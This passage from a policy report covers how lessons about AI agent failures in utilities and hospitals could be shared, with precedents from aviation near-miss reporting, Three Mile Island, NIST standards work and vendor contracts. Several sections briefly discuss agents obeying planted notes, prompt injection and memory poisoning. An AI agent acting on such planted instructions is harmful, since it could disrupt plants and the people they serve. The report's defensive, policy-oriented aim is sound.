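*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries want the law extended to 2035. The House has passed a bill that contains an extension. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists on adding a provision about free speech. As of late November, the two chambers had not agreed.

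The lapses seem to have done less damage than industry groups feared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, said he hadn't seen much change in sharing. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also described the effect of the first lapse as limited. The February extension applied retroactively, so companies that had kept sharing through the autumn got their protection back. But these were mostly companies that were already used to sharing. A utility that has never shared an agent trace needs a lawyer's approval to start, and the lawyer is more likely to refuse if the law might expire in three weeks.

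Gold Eagle faces the same uncertainty. Industry associations wrote to House leaders in July, saying the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" without the 2015 law, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The associations were lobbying for an extension, so they had reason to stress the danger.

### Can a lesson pass from developer to operator and back?

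CISA already has a written procedure that could connect the two. Its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, grew out of two exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies rehearsed their response to an AI security incident. Developers, vendors and operators can use it. Its checklists list what a voluntary report should contain, such as a description of the incident, the AI system involved and any signs of the attacker. CISA then analyses the report, decides with its partners what to do, and shares the information others need under the Traffic Light Protocol.

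The procedure is structured well, because one agency receives reports from both sides and can forward lessons in either direction. But it covers cybersecurity, so it suits the planted note better than the misread one. It also requires a lot of work from CISA's staff, and Andersen said in February that the agency was working to fill its depleted ranks.

AI developers have their own exchange, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to those models, and worrying new capabilities. Power companies and hospitals do not belong to the forum. A developer that finds a way to make agents obey planted notes can warn its competitors there, but a utility running the same kind of agent won't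 see the warning.

The water company may still benefit from the lesson through the products it uses. Several of the forum's members sell agents or the cloud services on which agents run, and they can change those products after a warning. The water company would then have a safer agent but wouldn't know what had been fixed, so it couldn't check whether its other tools had the same fault or whether the agent had already stored something harmful in its memory.

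When developers tell operators directly, they tend to begin with the largest. At a House hearing in June 2026, the chairman, Andy Ogles, said that one advanced model had gone to roughly 50 large companies so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). A short list makes sense when the information is dangerous, but small utilities will always be missing from it unless someone, probably their ISAC, receives the warning on their behalf.

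Operators find it harder to pass lessons to developers. The water company would normally start with the vendor's support desk. The vendor might decide that the note was badly written and close the case, since it has the same commercial reason as Amazon to prefer "user error". If it does forward the case, the developer will want the trace, which contains the company's data. The company may never hear whether anyone reproduced the fault. A contract could require the vendor to forward such cases and report back within, say, 30 days. An ISAC could also help, because a developer will find matching reports from five utilities harder to dismiss than a report from one.

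### The aviation model for near misses

The best-known system for sharing near misses came out of a plane crash. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia as it approached Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they thought this meant they could descend immediately. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The pump agent made a similar mistake when it took "together" in a sense the writer hadn't intended.

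The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to run the programme. NASA knew a lot about aviation and had no power over pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has operated since 1976 with FAA funding.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a written account. Analysts with long experience in aviation read it, and may phone the person to ask what happened. If they find an urgent hazard, such as a confusing light on a runway, they alert whoever can fix it. NASA sends the person back the part of the form with their name on it. It then removes or blurs other identifying details, including the airline and the exact date, before an account enters the public database. A monthly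 newsletter retells some of the accounts for other pilots.

People have a personal reason to take part. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can also avoid a fine or suspension by proving that they reported it within ten days, unless they committed another violation in the past five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

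NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. Nobody can use them to calculate how often anything happens, as NASA warns, because the accounts are voluntary and mostly unverified. People are probably more likely to report a mistake that radar has recorded than one nobody saw, since they then need the immunity. A count of reports therefore gives only a minimum for the number of events. It's also hard to know how many accidents the system has prevented, because aircraft, training and rules improved over the same decades.

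### How well the model fits agents

A system for reporting AI agent incidents and near misses would first need a host that operators trust. CISA has the closest ties with them, but it will be able to issue subpoenas once the mandatory reporting rule takes effect, which will make its role more like the FAA's than NASA's. NIST has technical staff and no power to punish utilities. The ISACs have their members' trust, but each covers only one sector. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railways, which shows that the method works outside aviation.

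Immunity would be more complicated than in aviation. The FAA can promise pilots protection because it is the main body they fear. The control-room operator who approved the pump schedule in 11 seconds fears her manager more, and the company is more afraid of a lawsuit, its state regulator or a dispute with the vendor. No single agency can protect them from all of these. Without waiting for Congress, a company can at least promise its staff that it won't discipline them for an honest report.

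Removing names from a report protects people less while few operators use agents. Thousands of pilots fly similar approaches every day, so a report without a date or airline could be about any of them. If only four water companies use a particular scheduling agent, readers who know the sector may guess which one had trouble with its pumps. The host could leave out the product and model version, but other users of that product need those details most. It might send those users the full report and everyone else a less detailed one.

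A pilot can also write a useful report from memory, because the pilot knows what the crew thought the clearance meant, but staff at the water company need the trace to see how the agent interpreted the note. The trace contains confidential details of staff and plant, and may also contain the vendor's instructions to the model, which a contract may forbid the company to disclose. Before signing, the company could negotiate an exception for reports to its ISAC and the government. If it has already signed, it can still report from its own records, which are enough to show other ISAC members that an overlap check is worth having.

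Publishing a report can also be riskier with agents. A report about a confusing clearance helps pilots without showing anyone how to crash a plane, but if a report includes the text of a planted instruction that worked, someone can copy it and try it at other utilities. Security researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. With prompt injection, that might mean waiting forever, because no single patch will stop it. The host could instead publish the safeguard, such as "Reject any schedule that takes two pumps out of service at once", which helps every utility and gives an attacker very little. Reports about accidental errors, such as a misread note, can be published without waiting for a fix.

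The host might also receive very few reports in its first years, because few operators run agents and fewer keep good traces. Later it could receive too many to analyse fully, since even NASA's analysts give only some of their reports a full analysis. Companies that watch their agents closely would also report more, so their product could look more dangerous than a worse one whose customers watch less closely.

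### What public databases capture

Three public or semi-public collections already record AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, online since 2020, contains more than a thousand cases of harm or near harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024.

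| Collection | How cases get in | What it captures about infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors review news stories and submissions from the public | Failures that the public noticed, usually without permissions or traces |
| OECD monitor | Software scans news from around the world and sorts it | Disruption of critical infrastructure, and "hazards" that could have led to it, if journalists covered them |
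| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Organisations submit cases, and MITRE removes their identities | Attacks on AI systems in use, described technically for other contributors |

The pump case would probably appear in none of them. No customer lost water, so no journalist would have written about it, and if the note was accurate, there was no attack for MITRE to describe. The OECD's category of hazards is in principle the closest to a near miss, but the OECD finds cases with software that scans newspapers, so it misses any near miss they don't report.

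A utility can search these collections for cases to use in a drill, and a regulator can see which kinds of failure have become public. The number of infrastructure cases is not a reliable measure of risk, because it rises when journalists take more interest in AI and leaves out failures that hospitals keep quiet.

### Proposals for a national hub

A single national hub would see patterns that the sector ISACs miss. Suppose a bad model update causes two failures at water companies, two at hospitals and two at banks. Each ISAC might treat its two failures as a coincidence. An analyst with all six reports would notice that the failures began on the same day and involved the same model. The AI-ISAC could do this if its organisers let it collect reports of failures as well as threats.

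Members of Congress have proposed other designs. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a 2024 House bill, would have had NIST consider how to track both security and safety incidents, but Congress didn't pass it. In November 2026 Representative Morgan Luttrell introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a board that would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. It would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face liability based on its findings.

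That board would work more like plane crash investigators than NASA's reporting system. It would choose a few major cases by majority vote and study them in depth. This would be valuable after a case like the Services Australia break-in, where outsiders had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. The board would have no reason to open a case about a pump that the controller refused to release.

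There are good reasons to be wary of collecting all incident reports in one place. A database of working attacks on utilities' agents would be an attractive target for attackers. Operators may also tell less to a stranger in Washington than to an analyst they have known for years. Nuclear plants have long studied one another's mistakes and have little reason to give up an arrangement that works.

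The sector ISACs could instead keep the detailed reports and pass on six facts from each: the agent's task, its permissions, the model version, the date, the kind of failure and the safeguard that stopped it. These would be enough to spot the bad update without revealing which hospital or water company it affected. Every ISAC would have to use the same categories for this to work. If one sector filed an event as "prompt injection", another filed it as "user error" and a third didn't file it at all, the same problem would look like two unrelated ones.

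## How shared lessons become common practice

Suppose the water company's ISAC sends 300 other utilities a one-page bulletin about the double-booked pumps. At each utility, somebody has to read it, realise that the utility's own agent could make the same mistake, and persuade whoever runs the scheduling software to add a check for overlapping repairs. Somebody also has to test the check and retest it each time the model changes. A utility that reads the bulletin and files it without adding the check is as likely to double-book its pumps as before. The US nuclear industry had this problem in the 1970s. After a serious accident, it set up an organisation to make plants act on each other's mistakes.

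### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water that removes heat from the reactor's cooling system. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, and apparently concluded that the reactor had enough water. They interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding more. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, someone closed a second valve and stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

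On 28 March 1979, much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressurizer rose, and operators cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This time the leak lasted more than two hours and the reactor core was severely damaged. President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. The commission estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the reactor and more if not, and the reactor never ran again.

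Several people had seen the danger. Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated the Davis-Besse event. More than a year before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. In January 1978, an NRC official warned that operators were likely to make this error. An engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, analysed the misleading water level and sent his work to the NRC and to Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to reply. None of these warnings led anyone to tell the utilities what their operators should do. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers.

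A notice might not have been enough. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports from other plants. They sometimes took months to pass a report to the right person, and the training department member who reviewed the summaries often took several more months. Operators had one two-hour class a year on events at other plants.

The plant had even acted on a lesson of its own, adding an indicator light to the control room after its relief valve stuck open a year before the accident. But the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, and on the day of the accident the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The water company's approval records have a similar defect, since they show that an operator clicked a button but not whether she read the schedule.

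Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, later titled his account of the two accidents *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The Kemeny Commission likewise found that operators had learned to keep the pressurizer at a specified level, and that the emergency procedure for a stuck valve was inadequate. A bulletin advising staff to be careful is unlikely to change much if it conflicts with their training and procedures. Someone has to rewrite the procedure and retrain the people who use it.

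### An industry that inspects itself

The companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Claims Journal (2010) says they acted on the commission's recommendation, while Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says they incorporated INPO before the commission published its final report.

INPO sends teams of evaluators to the plants, including experienced staff from other plants. They compare what they see with performance standards accepted by the industry, then brief the company's chief executive. INPO gives each plant a confidential numerical grade and follows up on any problems found. In slides on why INPO works, James Ellis, a former head of the organisation, listed these features along with "tough language", pressure from other companies and an effect on insurance rates.

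Insurance gives US nuclear companies a reason to listen to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of US reactors share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them. Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), argues in a blog post that INPO gets its power over plants from this arrangement, because a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A description of INPO published by the NRC also says the industry recognised that the actions of any one utility affect all the others.

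An evaluator who visits a site can check whether operators have learned the lesson in a bulletin, for example by asking the operator on duty what she would do if the water level rose while the pressure fell. If she gives the wrong answer, the lesson hasn't reached the control room, even if the training records indicate that it has.

The evidence that INPO made plants safer is suggestive but weak. Reliabilityweb credits INPO's evaluations and training with a key role in improving reliability and safety. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, reports steady improvement over 20 years, but attributes it to the utilities' own safety culture and the NRC as well as to INPO. Because INPO evaluates every US plant, researchers have no similar plants outside it for comparison. The people who praise INPO most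 tend to have worked for it or for its members.

INPO did not prevent every repeat. Davis-Besse lost all of its feedwater on 9 June 1985, almost eight years after the first event there, which also began with a loss of feedwater. NRC's *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater Event of June 9, 1985* lists the reliability of the same kind of relief valve among the issues that the NRC reviewed afterwards. Six years of peer evaluation had not removed the problem from the plant where the industry had first seen it. But one event at one plant doesn't show that INPO failed, since nobody knows how many others it prevented.

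A private inspector could also give the government regulator an excuse to do less. In 1991, the Government Accountability Office found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in some cases the NRC had not issued a notice about a safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry. This avoids duplicate warnings, but may leave people outside the industry with no official notice to read. The two organisations still work together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

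Operators of AI agents would find INPO hard to copy. It had 27 members when the NRC published its description, whereas the United States has tens of thousands of water systems. An accident at one nuclear company also harms the others. If one water company's agent drains a reservoir, the company in the next county loses nothing, so it has less reason to send its best planner on inspections or to accept criticism from outsiders.

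Parts of the method would still work on a small scale. Four neighbouring utilities could each lend one person for a day a year to visit the others. The visitors could watch an operator approve a schedule, then ask staff to revoke the agent's credentials and time how long it took. Cyber insurers could ask for the results before setting a premium. Such visits would supplement regulation. When a White House commission considered an equivalent of INPO for oil companies after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any new body would come on top of strong federal regulation.

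### Standards for agents in late 2026

Evaluators need standards to compare an operator with, and for AI agents few exist. NIST is working on several, all voluntary for private companies.

NIST's incident response guide, Special Publication (SP) 800-61, goes back to a 1991 document. New versions followed in 2004, 2012 and 2025, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). The planned update would cover attacks on AI in Part A and accidents such as the misread note in a possible Part B. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the last revision, took exactly a year to go from draft to final version. At that pace, a draft published in spring 2027 would become final in spring 2028. If the developer replaced the model every six months, the water company's model would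 be replaced twice in that time.

Operators could influence the guide through the "community of interest" NIST plans to set up. MeriTalk reports that members would exchange lessons and might run exercises together, and that NIST would use the results in later publications. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that organisations that build and test highly capable agents have a separate group, whose members have already commented on the October practices. Unless utilities join the community early, NIST may hear mainly about the failures developers see in testing.

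NIST also maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, and plans "overlays" that adapt it to AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, which announced the concept, describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with added guidance. With an overlay for agents, the water company would not have to decide by itself which controls apply to a program that reads notes and writes schedules. Two of the five planned overlays concern agents, one for single agents and one for groups. Progress has been slow. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. In early December 2026, the page's latest news was the project's change of name, and it still offered no draft for agents.

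Work on agents' identities is further along. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper made up largely of questions, such as whether an agent should keep one identity or receive a new one for each task, and how organisations should issue and revoke the agent's keys. The NCCoE received more than 600 responses. On 27 October, Harold Booth and three colleagues published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which sets out ten principles.

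According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's principles give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a record it cannot alter. The principles also separate an agent's permissions from its decisions. The water company applied that idea when it put the two-pump rule in the controller, where the rule holds even if a note misleads the model. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles, and a detailed practice guide is still to come.

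Some operators are developing their own practices in the meantime. Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone, two competing telecoms companies, are testing an agent that reads contracts and turns them into rules for who may access a network. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* describes four safeguards: a dry run, human approval of high-risk changes, a gradual rollout, and tests in which staff deliberately feed the agent conflicting or incomplete data. The partners want the project to become a blueprint for their industry, but it is still a trial. A Vodafone manager claims the agent does several weeks' work in a day.

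Volunteers and non-profits can publish faster than NIST. OWASP, a non-profit community known for its lists of software security risks, released a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. The list includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, memory poisoning and cascading failures. A security manager can go through it in an afternoon and consider how each risk could arise at a pumping station. Memory poisoning, for example, would be an attacker planting entries in the pump agent's memory. An agent misreading a note written in good faith is harder to classify, because most of the list concerns attacks.

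An unsigned web page, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, compares OWASP's list with NIST's older framework for managing AI risks and finds that the framework partly covers three of the list's ten items and does not cover the other seven. Two of the page's labels differ from OWASP's, so the count is only a rough guide.

In April 2026, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) released a guide that extends its widely used security controls to AI agents. CIS wrote the guide with two companies that sell security products for AI. The companies brought practical experience, but they also have a commercial interest in what the guide recommends.

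These documents mostly concern IT. For plants, many engineers start from IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems. Under it, they divide a plant into zones and control every connection between zones. The water company's one-way link from the pumps to the office fits this approach. In North America, large power companies must also follow the NERC CIP grid security rules, which include requirements for authorising changes to important systems.

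Engineers wrote both sets of rules for equipment that behaves the same way until someone changes it. An agent in the vendor's data centre can behave differently after an update that alters nothing in the plant, so a company could keep its zones and change records in order and not notice the difference. To close this gap, the rules would need to treat a new model, a new tool or a wider permission as a change to the plant when the agent's output affects the plant.

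### Contracts as the quickest route

An operator can put a lesson into a contract before it appears in a standard. A contract also binds the company that changes the model and holds most of the logs. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted notification clauses as well as audit rights. NIST's current incident response guide already recommends that companies state an outside provider's responsibilities in the contract, according to Morgan Lewis' *NIST Releases Updated Incident Response Guidance Under Its Cybersecurity Framework* (2025).

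An agent contract would need at least four clauses.

| Clause | What it should settle | Where the vendor may resist |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | Days of warning before a new model, tool or default setting; the right to keep the old version during testing | The developer may withdraw the old version on its own schedule |
| Incident notification | Hours from suspicion, not confirmation; a named contact at each company; failures at other customers too | Early warnings may be wrong and may look like an admission of fault |
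| Access to logs | Which records, in what format, how soon and for how long; permission to show them to the ISAC and regulators | Logs may reveal the vendor's instructions to the model or other customers' data |
| Right to stop the agent | The operator may cut it off at any time, without approval or penalty; the vendor helps hand over unfinished work | The agent may be built into a product that doesn't run without it |

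The second clause mentions other customers because of the nuclear case. A utility with that clause in its Babcock & Wilcox contract would have been entitled to hear about the stuck valves. The vendor can leave out the other customer's name.

The right to stop using an agent is of little use if the operator can't exercise it in practice. The maintenance software has to keep working with the agent switched off, and the operator should issue the agent's credentials from its own systems so that it can revoke them without outside help. The operator should test both the shutdown and the revocation before signing the contract.

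The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024), which oversees water security, gives water systems similar advice about vendors in general. It tells them to set a reasonable time limit for vendors to report new vulnerabilities and cyberattacks, write it into future contracts, and add penalties for missing it. It also refers them to sample wording from the Department of Energy. This advice doesn't mention agents. An agent that misreads a note hasn't been attacked and may not have revealed a vulnerability, so the water company would have to add "unintended actions" to the events the vendor must report.

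Large operators can negotiate these terms most easily. A vendor that wants to name Duke Energy as a customer has a reason to accept its clauses, but will probably offer a town with 4,000 water connections the standard contract. A vendor also can't promise its customers 60 days' notice of model changes if it rents the model from a developer that gives two weeks. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants also thought procurement channels could make it harder to get information during an incident. An operator that buys through a reseller, for instance, may have no contract with the company that holds the trace.

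An operator has the most bargaining power before the agent does any real work. Once planners depend on it, changing vendors means retraining staff and moving years of records, and the vendor knows this. So the operator should settle the four clauses before the pilot, even if the pilot is free.

Small utilities can share the work of buying and testing AI agents. Twenty of them could buy the same agent through a state association, with one lawyer and one contract. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI in critical infrastructure and reported in 2024 that differences in resources had a major effect on how well operators could manage AI risks. It recommended more mutual assistance, including shared staff in emergencies and joint vetting of products. However, if twenty utilities use the same agent, a faulty update could disrupt all of them at once.

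If the vendor refuses every change, a small utility can still keep the agent's permissions narrow without anyone's consent. It can leave the agent at step 1, where it only answers questions, or decide not to buy it.

Someone at the utility also has to use the clauses. One participant in CSET's workshop called responsibility for AI risk a "hot potato" that executives pass around. If nobody is responsible for the agent, nobody will answer when the vendor calls at 3 am or ask for the logs before they expire. A company can test this by requesting one day's trace during a drill and timing how long it takes to arrive.

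Companies rarely publish their contracts, so a clause that protected one utility helps others only if it becomes part of a shared template. ISACs and state associations are well placed to maintain one.

### Early rules or late ones

Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told a conference that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when the NCCoE begins this kind of project, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He also said that people disagree about whether agents need new standards or adaptations of existing ones, though more favour adaptation.

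Rules that come too early can make a bad practice permanent. Suppose a regulator had required in 2025 that a person approve every command an agent runs, which many people would have thought sensible. In Anthropic's later experiment, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the human approvers did, and NIST now lists the overuse of human approval as a poor practice. A company bound by the rule would have had to keep paying people to click "approve", and could have cited those approvals as proof of safety.

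Some of the nuclear industry's rules before Three Mile Island concerned the wrong things. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks, although a 1974 study had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could be just as damaging. The NRC required quality checks only for "safety-related" equipment, which did not include the relief valve, and the plant's owner did not go beyond the requirement. A utility could likewise leave the pump agent unchecked if a rule covered only agents that control equipment, because the pump agent only writes schedules.

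Voluntary guidance can also become a rule before anyone has tested it, and lawyers expect this to happen to the October practices. In Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, lawyers gave a similar warning about a NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity that was still a draft, open for comment until 30 January 2026. A company's lawyers may then prefer the draft's safeguards to better ones its engineers have found.

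Waiting has a downside too. The people who knew about the stuck valve in 1977 already knew what operators should do, and a short mandatory instruction would have taken very little to issue. With agents, NIST says that early deployments are "repeating a familiar pattern" of putting features ahead of security, with shared credentials, access keys that stay valid for too long, and permissions that are too broad. Security teams spent decades trying to end these practices, and nobody needs more evidence from agents to know that the practices are dangerous. David Soto, security chief at the cybersecurity company Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting" and that it should amend existing rules to explain how they apply to agents.

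The better course is to make some rules now and leave others for later. An agent needs its own identity, logs it can't alter, an owner who can stop it, and a vendor that announces changes. These requirements don't depend on how a particular model works, and they would make later lessons easier to learn. Error limits, review times and the number of planted errors vary with the model and the task, and operators have too little experience to set them for a whole sector.

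Even with the simple rules, a utility can tick the box by writing a stop procedure that nobody has ever tried. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking for a demonstration instead of a document. For example, an inspector could pick an agent and ask the night shift to revoke its access within ten minutes, return its unfinished work to people, and produce the trace. A small utility could pass without hiring a consultant, and good documentation alone would not be enough for a utility of any size.

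## How earlier software rollouts in these sectors were secured

Several times in the past 25 years, power companies and hospitals have installed new software before there were tested rules for securing it. Four of these rollouts are well documented: grid control systems joined to networks, smart meters, electronic health records, and security software that updates itself. They were documented because each cost a lot of public money or went badly wrong, so they probably make rollouts look more troubled than they usually are.

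### Control systems joined to networks

A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system lets staff in a power company's control room open a switch a hundred miles away. Engineers designed many of these systems to run in isolation and gave little thought to security. Utilities later connected them to office networks, and connected some indirectly to the internet, for example so that employees could monitor equipment remotely.

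In January 2003 the Slammer worm took down monitoring computers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor was idle and nobody lost power. But the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), through which the industry set its own reliability standards, found that the worm had also blocked commands at other utilities.

On 14 August 2003, the largest blackout in North American history hit an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) estimates that it cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had failed, and the control-room staff did not know for more than an hour. Investigators found no evidence of hacking, but they noticed loosely controlled access, poor patching and thin security documentation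 at some companies. Although the blackout was an accident, it added to the pressure for cybersecurity rules.

Work on those rules began before the blackout, so counting from the blackout understates how long they took. *Cyber Standards Final Rule* (Mix and Brenton, 2008) gives the full timeline. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US grid, asked an industry group for security standards in May 2002. NERC's board adopted a voluntary standard, Urgent Action 1200, on 13 August 2003, the day before the blackout. The request for a permanent standard had come three months earlier.

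The blackout had more effect on who could enforce the standards. The task force's first recommendation was to make reliability standards mandatory. FERC's *Cyber and Grid Security* explains that Congress then gave FERC the authority to approve binding standards, including for cybersecurity, in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

The permanent standards still took four years and eight months from request to approval. Thirteen months passed before drafting began. Drafting and the industry's vote took 21 months, and NERC needed another five to submit the result. FERC then spent almost 17 months on its review. In September 2006, three years after the blackout, the task force reported that three of 14 security recommendations were fully in place and the other 11 were waiting for regulators.

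In January 2008, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved eight binding standards for electricity companies in *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. The standards require companies to identify their critical computers, control access to them, train staff, report incidents and prepare to recover. FERC told the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote the standards, to remove wording that let companies rely on "reasonable business judgment" or simply accept a risk, but left the existing text in force until the changes were ready. Companies had three years to phase the standards in.

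Better evidence also took years to arrange. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force had wanted recorders with synchronised clocks at key points on the grid by the end of 2004. In mid-2006 the relevant standards were only approaching a vote, and the task force conceded that its date had been unrealistic. The water company also needs to synchronise the clocks that timestamp its agent trace, though on a much smaller scale.

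### Smart meters

A smart meter reports a household's electricity use to the utility over a network, and many models let the utility cut off the supply remotely. In February 2009 the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a US stimulus law, put $4.5 billion into modernising the grid, partly for smart meters. That summer IOActive, a security company, showed in a simulation that a worm could spread from meter to meter. An attacker who controlled enough meters could have cut off a neighbourhood's electricity.

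The subsidy gave the government some influence over the utilities, though no disaster had forced them to act. The Department of Energy required companies that wanted a grant to submit a cybersecurity plan. This was faster than regulation could have been, but it didn't work very well. In 2012 the department's inspector general reported that three of the five plans reviewed were incomplete.

Congress told NIST to coordinate standards for the smart grid in December 2007, more than a year before the stimulus law. NIST published its voluntary *Guidelines for Smart Grid Cyber Security* in August 2010, 18 months after that law. In January 2011 the Government Accountability Office found that the guidelines did not cover attacks that combine physical and electronic means, and that nobody was checking whether companies followed them. In July 2011 FERC decided not to adopt a first set of smart grid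 standards because too few people agreed on them. FERC had little power over meters in any case, because the law leaves the local networks that serve homes to the states.

Utilities mostly buy AI agents with their own money or receive them inside products they already own, so the federal government has comparable influence only over the deployments it funds. The Department of Energy could require projects such as the Scalable Agentic Grid Engine to have a tested stop procedure, not just a written plan.

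### Electronic health records

The same stimulus law paid hospitals and doctors to replace paper charts with electronic health records. According to government figures, about 9% of US hospitals had at least a basic system in 2008 and 84% had one in 2015.

In 2005 Ross Koppel and colleagues described 22 ways one hospital's drug-ordering software made medication errors more likely. For instance, doctors had to look through several screens to see all of a patient's drugs. In March 2009, a month after the stimulus law, Koppel and David Kreda warned that vendors' contracts made hospitals liable for harm from faulty software, even when the vendor knew of the fault.

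The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, examined the problem in its November 2011 report *Health IT and Patient Safety*. Some contracts for health software had confidentiality clauses that discouraged users from sharing information about safety problems, including screenshots. A doctor who found a confusing display might therefore be unable to show it to a colleague at another hospital with the same software. The institute's panel could not say how much harm the software did, partly because these clauses limited the evidence available.

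The panel wanted vendors to report deaths, serious injuries and unsafe conditions, and users to report them voluntarily and in confidence, much as pilots report to NASA. It also wanted an independent body to investigate. One member, Richard Cook, dissented because he thought the software should face the same strict review as high-risk medical devices. The government did not set up an investigation board, but in January 2014 it published the SAFER guides, a set of voluntary safety checklists. Congress banned the restrictive clauses in December 2016. The regulation that put the ban into effect appeared in May 2020 and also stopped vendors from enforcing such clauses in existing contracts.

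Most hospitals had been subject to a federal rule on the security of patients' data since 2005. The rule dealt with attackers and leaks, so it did little about screens that led doctors to order the wrong dose. The reporting laws described earlier leave a similar gap for misread notes.

Hospitals' experience is the best evidence for negotiating the terms of an agent contract before signing it. A utility that needs its vendor's permission to show an agent's trace to its information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is in much the same position as a doctor who needed a software vendor's permission to share a screenshot. If lawmakers took as long to act as they did for hospitals, the utility would have to wait until about 11 years after buying the agent to share traces freely.

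### Automatic security updates

Security software companies send out updates constantly because new attacks keep appearing. A bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In April 2010, McAfee released an update that misidentified a vital part of Windows XP as a virus, crashing computers around the world, including in hospitals.

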